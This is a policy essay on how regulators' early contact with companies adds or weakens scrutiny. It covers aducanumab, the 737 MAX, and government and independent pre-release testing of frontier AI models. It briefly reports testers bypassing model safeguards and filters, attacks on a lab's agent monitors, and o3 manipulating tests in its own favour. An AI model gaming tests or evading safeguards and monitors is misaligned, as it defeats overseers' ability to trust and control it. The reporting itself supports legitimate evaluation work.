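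Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022) notes that Democrats led both committees, but some of the most damaging findings come from FDA's own review. That review defended the collaboration partly by citing Dunn's view that one of the trials might be "a home run". The committees reply that FDA agreed to collaborate before anyone had done the analysis needed to tell whether it was.

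The contact also came too late to improve the trials, because Biogen and FDA had already seen the results and could change only how they analysed and presented them. The working group, which included Biogen, moved from advising on the evidence to judging it. EMA's scientific advice, by contrast, excludes any early evaluation of trial data.

The number of patients this put at risk is harder to establish. FDA first approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had covered only its early stages. Some Biogen staff privately doubted that the evidence justified this. FDA narrowed the approval a month later. Three of its outside advisers resigned, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, eventually refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, according to Fortune (2022). Biogen earned only $3 million from the drug in 2021, equivalent to about 54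 people taking it for a year at the original price of $56,000. The broad approval therefore probably exposed few patients to danger, in large part because of the hospitals and insurers that refused the drug.

Dunn may still have been right about the biology. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, a similar drug, had slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people, although a similar drug from Roche failed two months later. But success with lecanemab would not strengthen the evidence for aducanumab.

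### The 737 MAX

In the aducanumab case, officials knew the data thoroughly and became close to the company. By contrast, some of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials making decisions about Boeing's 737 MAX had out-of-date information.

Boeing applied for approval in January 2012, according to a timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (OIG, 2020), and the FAA granted it in March 2017. Unlike European scientific advice, the talks described here took place after the application, but Boeing was still designing the aircraft. One new feature was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot.

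The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* quotes the minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They wrote that there might be "greater certification and training impact" if they stressed that it was new. They decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an older system, Speed Trim. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA agreed to the plan.

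The original MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing told the FAA that the system would switch on only in limited conditions, and the agency did not review it in detail. That might have been a reasonable way to save officials' time if the description had stayed true.

On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign of MCAS that let it act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed, believing that MCAS still worked as originally designed. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign when he made the request.

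The FAA's test pilots, who flew the plane in the last months before approval, did learn of the change. But the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment had not heard about it when he recommended letting Boeing oversee the system itself, according to an account in The Columbian of the inspector general's 2020 findings. Boeing also withheld a revised hazard assessment, which showed that an unwanted activation could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react, though Boeing assumed that pilots would need only four.

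Meanwhile, the FAA was handing over more of the certification work to Boeing. In late 2013 Boeing was responsible for 28 of the 87 certification plans, and by March 2017 it was responsible for all 91. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on two flights, and the system repeatedly forced the nose down until the planes crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, between the two crashes.

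Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA as new and reported its wider operating range, and had let FAA staff watch the expanded version in flight tests. Part of this is true, and an FAA draft review found that Boeing had broken no certification requirement. But according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors to conspiring to defraud the United States. The department says that Boeing deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need, and that the group based its decision on incomplete and inaccurate information.

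Early information can become outdated even when nobody lies. The FAA had relied on a description of weaker software for at least two decisions, one about the manual and one about who would oversee the system. Both decisions remained in effect when Boeing changed the design. The test pilots had newer information, but nobody made sure that it reached the engineer or the official responsible for training.

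International experts who reviewed the case thought that if the FAA's technical staff had understood MCAS, the agency would probably have demanded a special study of it, called an issue paper, and that the study would probably have found the danger. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on the 737 MAX, none specifically about MCAS. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process and still ended up with a "significant misunderstanding" of the software. The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations. The OIG's website still lists two as open, including one to require formal records of approvals by the group that agreed to the change in the manual.

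A frontier lab's development plan could become outdated much faster than Boeing's description did. An official might decide in the spring that a planned model needs no special tests, but the model the lab finishes in the autumn could be much more capable than the one the official considered.

### When advice adds scrutiny and when it replaces it

| | European advice on trials | Aducanumab | 737 MAX |
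|---|---|---|---|
| What officials discussed with the company | How to test the medicine | What the results of stopped trials meant | How the software was meant to work |
| What could still change | The trial | The analysis and the argument | The software, which Boeing did change |
| Effect on later scrutiny | Assessors usually received better evidence | The working group stopped inviting the main internal critics | The FAA skipped a detailed review and delegated the work |

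European advice seems to add scrutiny mainly because the company and the agency discuss the trial before either knows the result. A company that has settled on its main measure of benefit can't easily switch to a more favorable one afterwards, and an adviser who wants to help the company can do little except ask for a better trial. With aducanumab, by contrast, FDA and Biogen already knew which of the two trials looked good when they decided how to interpret them.

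The FAA used early information to decide what it could safely ignore. Every agency has to do this because it can't study everything equally. But this makes the first description of a product, which the company writes, very valuable to the company.

Separating advisers from judges would have helped only partly. The FDA found another way to approve aducanumab although the outside panel and the internal council were both unenthusiastic about it. At the FAA, different people already handled different parts of the job, which made it easier for news of the redesign to get lost. A separate judge needs to see the current product and the agency staff's objections, and the agency has to take the judge's verdict seriously.

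Testing the finished product does not guarantee independence either. When the FAA tested pilots' reactions in a simulator before letting the 737 MAX fly again, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the tests, according to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

Investigators examined aducanumab and the 737 MAX because something had gone wrong, and Congress never looks into many of the FDA's other meetings with drug companies, so the two cases can't show how often early contact does harm. They do suggest that the amount of contact is a poor guide to the risk. FDA staff dealt with Biogen more than twice a week on average, while important parts of the FAA heard too little from Boeing. An agency that cut back its meetings in response to the aducanumab case would make a failure like the one at the FAA more likely.

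## What have governments' early looks at frontier models changed?

The Federal Aviation Administration got into trouble partly because it relied on an outdated description of Boeing's software. Governments are less likely to make that mistake with frontier labs, because they mostly test trained models and rarely see plans. But they usually test late, when the lab is already planning a launch, and neither the British nor the American institute can order a lab to wait.

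### What the labs agreed to

In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government early access to their models. At Britain's AI safety summit that November, leading developers and a group of governments agreed that governments should help test the most advanced models, including before release. The promises were voluntary. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the big developers had not yet let Britain's AI Safety Institute test a model before launch.

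The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, covering major new models before and after release. That autumn it joined the British institute in testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) called this one of the first real signs of collaboration between such bodies, but noted that Britain seemed to be leaning away from making tests compulsory.

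In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI, as the American institute is now called. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their own agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and that all five major American labs were now taking part. That count leaves out Meta. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

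The labs are supposed to give CAISI pre-release versions of their models regularly, sometimes with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, so testers who can switch off the refusals learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy. But the public can't easily check the terms. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters in June that details of the May agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

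Testers get access to models at different stages of development. OpenAI says it has given outsiders early "checkpoints", saved versions of an unfinished model, since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it reported that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was preparing to launch. Early access may still be brief. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was one of those assessors, and it complained that it had less time with o3 than with an earlier model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

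A checkpoint lets testers find a fault while the lab is still training the model. Training plans would give them information even earlier, but there is very little public evidence that any government receives them. President Biden's reporting requirement for developers covered planned training, but it ended in January 2025. OpenAI said it had shown American officials its plans for GPT-5.6, but the model was almost ready to launch by then, so these were probably release plans rather than training plans.

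### Faults found and repaired

The best evidence that early looks make models safer comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could have taken over a user's session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI found them after the product's release, but its staff had used early access to learn how the system worked.

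From May 2025 the British institute also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by making engineering changes and to others by retraining its filters or enforcing its policies differently.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The testers found several ways around them, including one that worked on a wide range of questions. Anthropic decided that blocking this method would not be enough and redesigned that part of its safeguards.

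In both cases, the lab made a documented change to address an identifiable risk. There is fairly good reason to think it would not have made the change alone, because its own testers had missed the fault. This is stronger evidence than most of the fintech sandboxes produced. But the companies wrote both accounts after fixing the faults, and labs have little reason to describe faults they decided not to fix.

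The institutes' own report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less favorable. In most of the American institute's tests, publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic released the model in October 2024, four weeks before the report came out, so customers were already using it when they could first read about the weakness. Delaying the release might have achieved little, though, because many models had the same weakness at the time.

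CAISI had carried out 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, according to *US to safety test new AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. It did not specify whether any test had stopped a release. If five of the 40 had led to publicly known repairs, the other 35 could have found nothing, found faults that the lab fixed quietly, or found faults that the lab ignored. Each possibility would lead to a different view of the institute, but the published record doesn't distinguish between them.

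No published account appears to describe a lab cancelling or postponing a launch because of an institute's finding. Releases did change in 2026, but Anthropic itself decided to withhold Mythos, and the White House and the Commerce Department imposed the restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. The institutes seem able to persuade a lab to make a repair that takes engineers a few days, but there is no sign yet that they can persuade one to give up months of revenue.

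A test that finds no problems also has limits. METR found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, and it warned that testing a model's capabilities before launch is not "a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

### Advance notice about Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems first. The company said it had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with American officials, and its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed a week later that it had briefed the Trump administration. Neither statement made clear how much warning the officials had received or whether they had seen test results.

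Most of the government's visible response came after the announcement. By early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). It was also drafting guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models, even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" two months earlier. That label had effectively blacklisted Anthropic, which probably made it harder for the government to use the advance notice, because some agencies would have struggled to get the model and check their own systems with it.

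Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said that officials were already working on a plan for Pentagon-led testing of AI for government use before Mythos appeared. So the briefing may have sped up existing plans or had no effect on them.

Private companies made the clearest use of the time. Those with access could look for flaws in their software before criminals had a comparable tool, much as supporters of early warning hope. But Anthropic chose most of those companies, and the head start was short. Axios wrote on 5 May, four weeks after Mythos was announced, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it. A hospital that learns of a danger in April and needs until August to replace its old software gets little benefit from four weeks. It would have gained more if officials had known months earlier, while the model was in training, that a jump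 in hacking ability was likely. It is unclear whether Anthropic itself could have predicted that.

### Who tests first

In September 2026 the British institute lost some of its access to new models because the American government wanted to see them first. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026), published in the London newspaper City AM, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from the institute until the American government had tested them. A senior official said that Washington wanted American systems to be secure before the labs shared models with allies, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model.

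Anthropic had not given the institute its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and said access was at first limited to American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not received Mythos 5.1 but said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

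The request concerned only the order of testing, but the order can determine whether a second tester gets any time. If a lab finishes a model six weeks before its planned launch and American agencies take the full 30 days that the government's voluntary framework allows, the British institute would have 12 days left. If the lab finished the model a month before launch, the institute would have none.

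Washington's position has some merit. Every extra organisation with an unreleased model is another place from which someone could steal it, and a government may reasonably want to repair its own networks before others learn what the model can do. But a second tester finds faults that the first misses. If each institute had a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, and they worked independently, the chance that both would miss it would be 16%, compared with 40% for one institute alone. The real gain is probably smaller, since the two have worked together and may use similar methods.

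The Trump administration soon reversed the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) carried a Reuters account of a Telegraph story from 11 October, which said that American developers could again give the British institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The episode lasted only a few weeks in public, but it showed that the institute's position is weak because it relies on the goodwill of American companies, which must consider what their own government wants.

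### Evaluators inside the labs

Private evaluators have recently had closer access to the labs' work than governments had in most of their published testing. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could read the models' raw "chains of thought", the reasoning they write out before answering. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

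In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further and give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including to how the company trains its models. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic compared these outside assessors, who are embedded in a lab, to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Unlike bank examiners, they work for private organisations and have no legal powers.

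Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. It therefore lets outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions. According to Sizov's Ukrainian account of the terms (2026), METR's six people have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can demand cuts in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

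OpenAI's arrangements, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, are narrower. OpenAI chose four organisations and agreed a separate task with each.

| Evaluator | Time | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Anthropic can demand cuts in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for cuts of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
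| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | For the first, checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | OpenAI can cut confidential information and ask for a delay |
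| Goodfire at OpenAI | A continuing collaboration | The internal workings of models in training | It will publish some findings, but mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

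The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap because it covers any danger that arises inside the company before release. The board committee would hear of it, but Transluce's published terms do not mention telling a government. Officials who want early warning would depend on the board or the company to pass it on.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation of another rule, which bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge. It also means that an engineer's informal warning, the kind Bennett hopes resident supervisors will hear, may never reach the public. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

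Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) makes the same comparison, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Even so, OpenAI is letting outsiders examine training as well as the finished product. Apollo, for example, will look at whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers' control, and whether safeguards would catch any attempt.

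### METR's first reports from Anthropic

METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

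This comes closer to showing officials a development plan than ordinary model testing does, and it could help them decide how quickly to prepare. But readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors move faster. METR had the right to reveal that evidence had been removed, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

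The assessment began in August, and its terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information. The categories of removable information announced in October sound narrower, but they still include details of how Anthropic builds its models, so it is too early to say how much more the public will see.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's account of the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A threshold helps only if the lab acts when a model crosses it, and the reports do not establish that Anthropic made its models any safer as a result of the review.

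### Signs of capture

Critics of the arrangement think METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few people, and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

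These conditions are close to those that Kwak expects to produce cultural capture. METR refuses payment, which removes one material reward, but an evaluator still needs access, and will need it again for its next report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that METR carried out without any company's help. It could do so because anyone can download those models, though only after their release. An evaluator needs the lab's permission to see a closed model before release.

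Still, the evaluators have so far shown little sign of adopting the developers' outlook. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold and told readers how much evidence was missing. Apollo went further. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December, less than three weeks after its pilot was announced, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its access and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

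Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that a lab might buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that lab. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could help with individual staff who hope for a job at the lab.

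The government institutes are harder to judge because they publish less about their dealings with the labs. They have reported some unwelcome results, including the weak safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their testers plainly looked hard for faults in 2025. This is some evidence that friendly contact had not made them lenient. But it reveals little about the tests they chose not to run or the findings they withheld, and outsiders have none of the drafts or messages needed to apply Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. A captured institute could keep reporting small faults that labs are happy to fix while avoiding any question whose answer might delay a launch, and its public record might look much like that of a careful institute with no legal powers.

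## What a frontier lab could share, when, and with what safeguards

If labs and AI safety institutes agreed beforehand what a lab should share and when, outsiders could later compare what officials knew with what they did. They could then more easily tell a careful institute from a captured one. At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess their models' risks "before and during training" where appropriate. They also promised to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details too sensitive to publish.

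The labs' own policies can be vaguer. Google DeepMind's safety framework lists information that it "may" give governments once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the company at 50% for information sharing because of such wording. The provision is also little use to officials who want to see a plan, because it applies only after a model has become dangerous.

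### Eight things to share before training

In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) turned the Seoul promises into a list of eight items to share. He thinks sharing them would take a lab little effort, because it already knows when, where and how it will train. The table adapts his list and adds some likely uses and harms.

| What the lab shares | Who could use it, and for what decision | What a leak could do |
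|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | An institute, to decide when to keep testers free | Competitors could time their own launches to beat the lab's |
| Expected computing power | An institute, to decide whether the model needs closer scrutiny | Competitors could estimate the lab's costs and the model's performance |
| Description of the training data | Biosecurity specialists, to decide whether to ask the lab to leave something out | Competitors could copy a valuable source, and copyright owners could find evidence for lawsuits |
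| Expected capabilities and risks | Ministers and defence agencies, to decide what to prepare for | Competitors could speed up, and thieves could learn which model is worth stealing |
| Plan for monitoring the model during training, and for when to stop | An institute, to decide whether the lab would notice a surprise in time | Attackers could learn what the monitoring misses |
| Location, owner, power source and size of the computing cluster | Security agencies, to decide what to protect and to look for undeclared training runs | Attackers could choose a target |
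| Security measures | Security agencies, to decide whether the lab needs help before it starts | Thieves could find the weak points |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | An institute, to decide whether to ask for more time or add its own tests | Little, since labs usually publish this after training |

For five of the eight items, Belfield concludes that someone must weigh the commercial cost of publication against the benefit to society, but he does not weigh them himself. Delaying publication would settle some of these cases. Training dates and computing power lose much of their commercial value once the model is on sale, so an institute could publish them then. Details of a lab's security may help a thief for years, so the institute should probably never publish them.

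The list has little about how a lab uses its own unreleased models, which now do much of the work of building the next ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with four questions. The first three are which worrying behaviours the lab watches for and how it would respond, how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones, and what safeguards the internal models have. The fourth is what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how. If that proportion fell from 90% to 20% between two reports, officials would know that the lab was trusting its models with much more of the work.

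Some of these answers could do harm if they became public. A lab that learned a competitor had moved most of its computing power to internal research might feel it had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest sharing such figures only with regulators or trusted outsiders, or publishing them in a less precise form.

They accept that nobody can fully check a report without access to the models and systems it describes, but they think labs have only weak incentives to mislead because regulators can later use the written record against them. That seems optimistic when officials are unlikely to detect a false report.

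### Trade secrets and public records

A lab that gives a plan to a public body may worry that a journalist or competitor could ask for a copy. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal agencies' records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when a company keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A development plan would probably meet that test. Britain's law exempts information given in confidence, but its separate exemption for commercial interests applies only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

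A lab's lawyers may want more certainty that the information it shares will stay confidential. The White House order of June 2026 sets confidentiality terms for the government's access to covered models, but its clause on models "under development" contains none. The unpublished framework may fill that gap, although only Congress could create a new exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires labs to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models to the state, and exempts those summaries from its public records law.

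The more information a law keeps secret, the harder it is to notice if the institute is being lenient with labs. A reasonable compromise would exempt the lab's plan from disclosure but not the institute's log of who met whom and when. Labs might object that competitors could infer from a sudden run of meetings that a launch was near, so the institute could withhold the log until after release.

### When several labs confide in one institute

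Belfield thinks a lab can tell the public or a government its plans without raising problems under competition law. Problems arise when competitors privately exchange the same information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that labs exchanging planned release dates or prices may compete less, even without a formal agreement.

An institute that hears from every lab could accidentally pass one lab's commercial plans to another. If an official mentions that a competitor won't launch before June, a lab that had planned to release in March might delay. The delay might be good for safety, but competition law exists to prevent this kind of effect. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that labs need a government or private intermediary to share safety information, because sharing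 it directly could break the law. The intermediary would have to pass on the safety lesson and leave out dates, prices and customers.

Felstead thinks that American courts would probably allow most safety cooperation, but that the cost and uncertainty of a case may still deter labs. He favours an exemption modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also supports a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on security risks.

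In autumn 2026 AI companies asked for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that existing law already leaves labs more room than the debate suggests. A lab doesn't need the exemption to show an institute its plans or, as Felstead points out, to obey a law that ordered a pause.

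### Can the institute keep a secret?

An institute that holds five labs' plans is an attractive target for spies. In February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks, learned that hackers had broken into its email. They had spied on more than 100 accounts for over a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). JPMorgan and BNY stopped sending the agency information electronically. Banking Dive reported that Citi did not cut back, because it had never routinely emailed classified information.

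Those banks have to deal with their supervisor even if they doubt its security, but a lab in a voluntary scheme could stop sharing. An institute could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive parts of a plan at the lab and keeping only a cryptographic "hash", a short code computed from the document. If the lab later altered the plan, the code would no longer match. But officials would have to go back to the lab whenever they wanted to check a detail.

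Information can also spread further within a government than the lab expected. The American institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A company in a dispute with the administration, as Anthropic has been, might hesitate to confide in staff who report there. A sharing agreement should therefore name the offices that may read a plan and what they may use it for.

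### When the forecast is wrong

Even a secure institute will receive some bad forecasts. Belfield proposes checking whether the dates, computing power, data and expected capabilities roughly fit together. This can expose a careless or dishonest plan, but not a mistake the whole field is making.

Asking labs for probabilities would help regulators. A lab might forecast a 70% chance that its model will pass a certain hacking test. If it made ten such forecasts for each of four models a year, officials would have 40 results to compare with its predictions. They could then learn whether the lab was habitually overconfident without accusing it of lying about any one model. The lab's lawyers would probably dislike this, because a written forecast of a 30% chance of disaster would look very bad in court if the disaster happened.

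### An invented training run

In this invented example, a lab plans to train a model for 120 days using 10²⁷ operations and release it 90 days after training ends. It agrees to notify an institute 60 days before training starts. It must also send an update if its planned computing power grows by a quarter, or if an early checkpoint passes an agreed capability threshold. The institute gets access to the finished model 30 days before release. Days in the table count from the start of training.

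| Day | What the lab does | What the institute could do |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | Sends its plan, with release expected on day 210 | Check that the figures fit together, suggest changes to data or security, reserve testers |
| 0 | Starts training | Ask for proof that the promised security is in place |
| 45 | Reports that a checkpoint has passed the threshold for finding software flaws | Ask to test the checkpoint, urge limits on internal use, warn defence agencies |
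| 80 | Reports that it will use a quarter more computing power, which moves the end of training to day 150 and release to day 240 | Revise its own forecast and rebook the testers |
| 150 | Finishes the main training run | Compare the results with the plan and settle the final tests |
| 210 | Gives access to the finished model | Test the model and its safeguards, report faults, check repairs |
| 240 | Releases the model | Publish a summary and, later, the log of contacts |

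Officials can first check whether the lab's figures are consistent. A run of 10²⁷ operations in 120 days needs about 10²⁰ operations a second. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the lab needs about 240,000 chips. With only 100,000, the run would take about 290 days, so if the plan listed that many, officials would ask whether the lab had made a mistake or had more chips elsewhere.

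Sixty days is probably enough for the lab to remove some dangerous biology papers from its training data. It may not be enough to rebuild weak security, and an institute without legal powers could then only ask the lab to start training later. A longer notice period would help, but the lab's plan would be vaguer that early and more likely to change.

The report on day 45 is the most valuable. The lab had expected to pass the threshold near the end of the run, but it has done so with only a little over a third of the planned computing power. Without the report, the institute might first learn of the danger on day 210, a month before release. With it, the institute has 195 days before release, enough time for a hospital that needs four months to replace old software. The institute could advise hospitals to replace it without mentioning the lab.

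A checkpoint that stayed below the threshold would have been weaker evidence of safety, because unfinished models are often bad at following instructions.

The update on day 80 helps mainly with the schedule. A quarter more computing power would reduce a model's prediction error by only about 1%, if error scales with computing power to the exponent −0.05, an illustrative figure in line with early research. A new method in later training could matter much more and use little extra computing power. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives this as one reason to treat computing power as a first screen and not as a measure of danger. The lab should therefore also report any major change in later training or in the tools it gives the model.

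Charnock and colleagues would require the lab to update the institute after any significant change or every 90 days, counting from the first notice, whichever came first. They admit that frequent reports could tempt a lab to rush them.

The final 30 days match the period in the American government's voluntary framework. An earlier draft of the order had 90 days, and industry leaders pressed for 14, according to The Record. If initial testing takes 20 days and repairs take another five, a 30-day period leaves five days to check the repairs, while a 14-day period would end before the initial testing was finished.

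In this example the lab shares a plan and later gives access to a model, but it never asks permission to train or release one. If the institute finds something alarming on day 230, it can tell ministers and urge a delay, but someone else would need the legal power to order that delay. Labs may still suspect that they will be required to get permission later. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield describes how a duty to give notice could expand to require a risk assessment and eventually approval before training. A lab that opposes approval therefore has some reason to oppose the duty to give notice too.

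### Matching safeguards to failures

The failures in other industries had different causes, so an institute would need several safeguards. The table lists as objectors those who would probably lose something from each safeguard.

| What could go wrong | Safeguard | Main cost | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official defends advice she gave earlier | Someone else judges the finished model | A second person has to learn the lab's systems | Institutes short of staff, and labs that must explain everything twice |
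| Officials and a lab settle important questions in unrecorded talks, as with aducanumab | Log every contact and publish the log later | People speak less freely | Labs and security agencies |
| Officials rely on an outdated description, as with the 737 MAX | Require updates and review every decision based on the old version | More paperwork and some false alarms | Labs |
| A team comes to share the lab's outlook | Rotate staff | The institute loses knowledge of the lab | Managers who have to train replacements |
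| One lab's habits become the standard for all | Put the same questions to every lab and compare the answers | One lab may learn another's secrets | Labs with unusual methods |
| Officials favour or punish a lab for political reasons | Publish criteria, deadlines and reasons | Labs may design models to fall just below a threshold | Security agencies and officials who want a free hand |
| The institute becomes lenient and nobody notices | Admit a third party | Slower talks and a greater risk of leaks | Labs and some officials |

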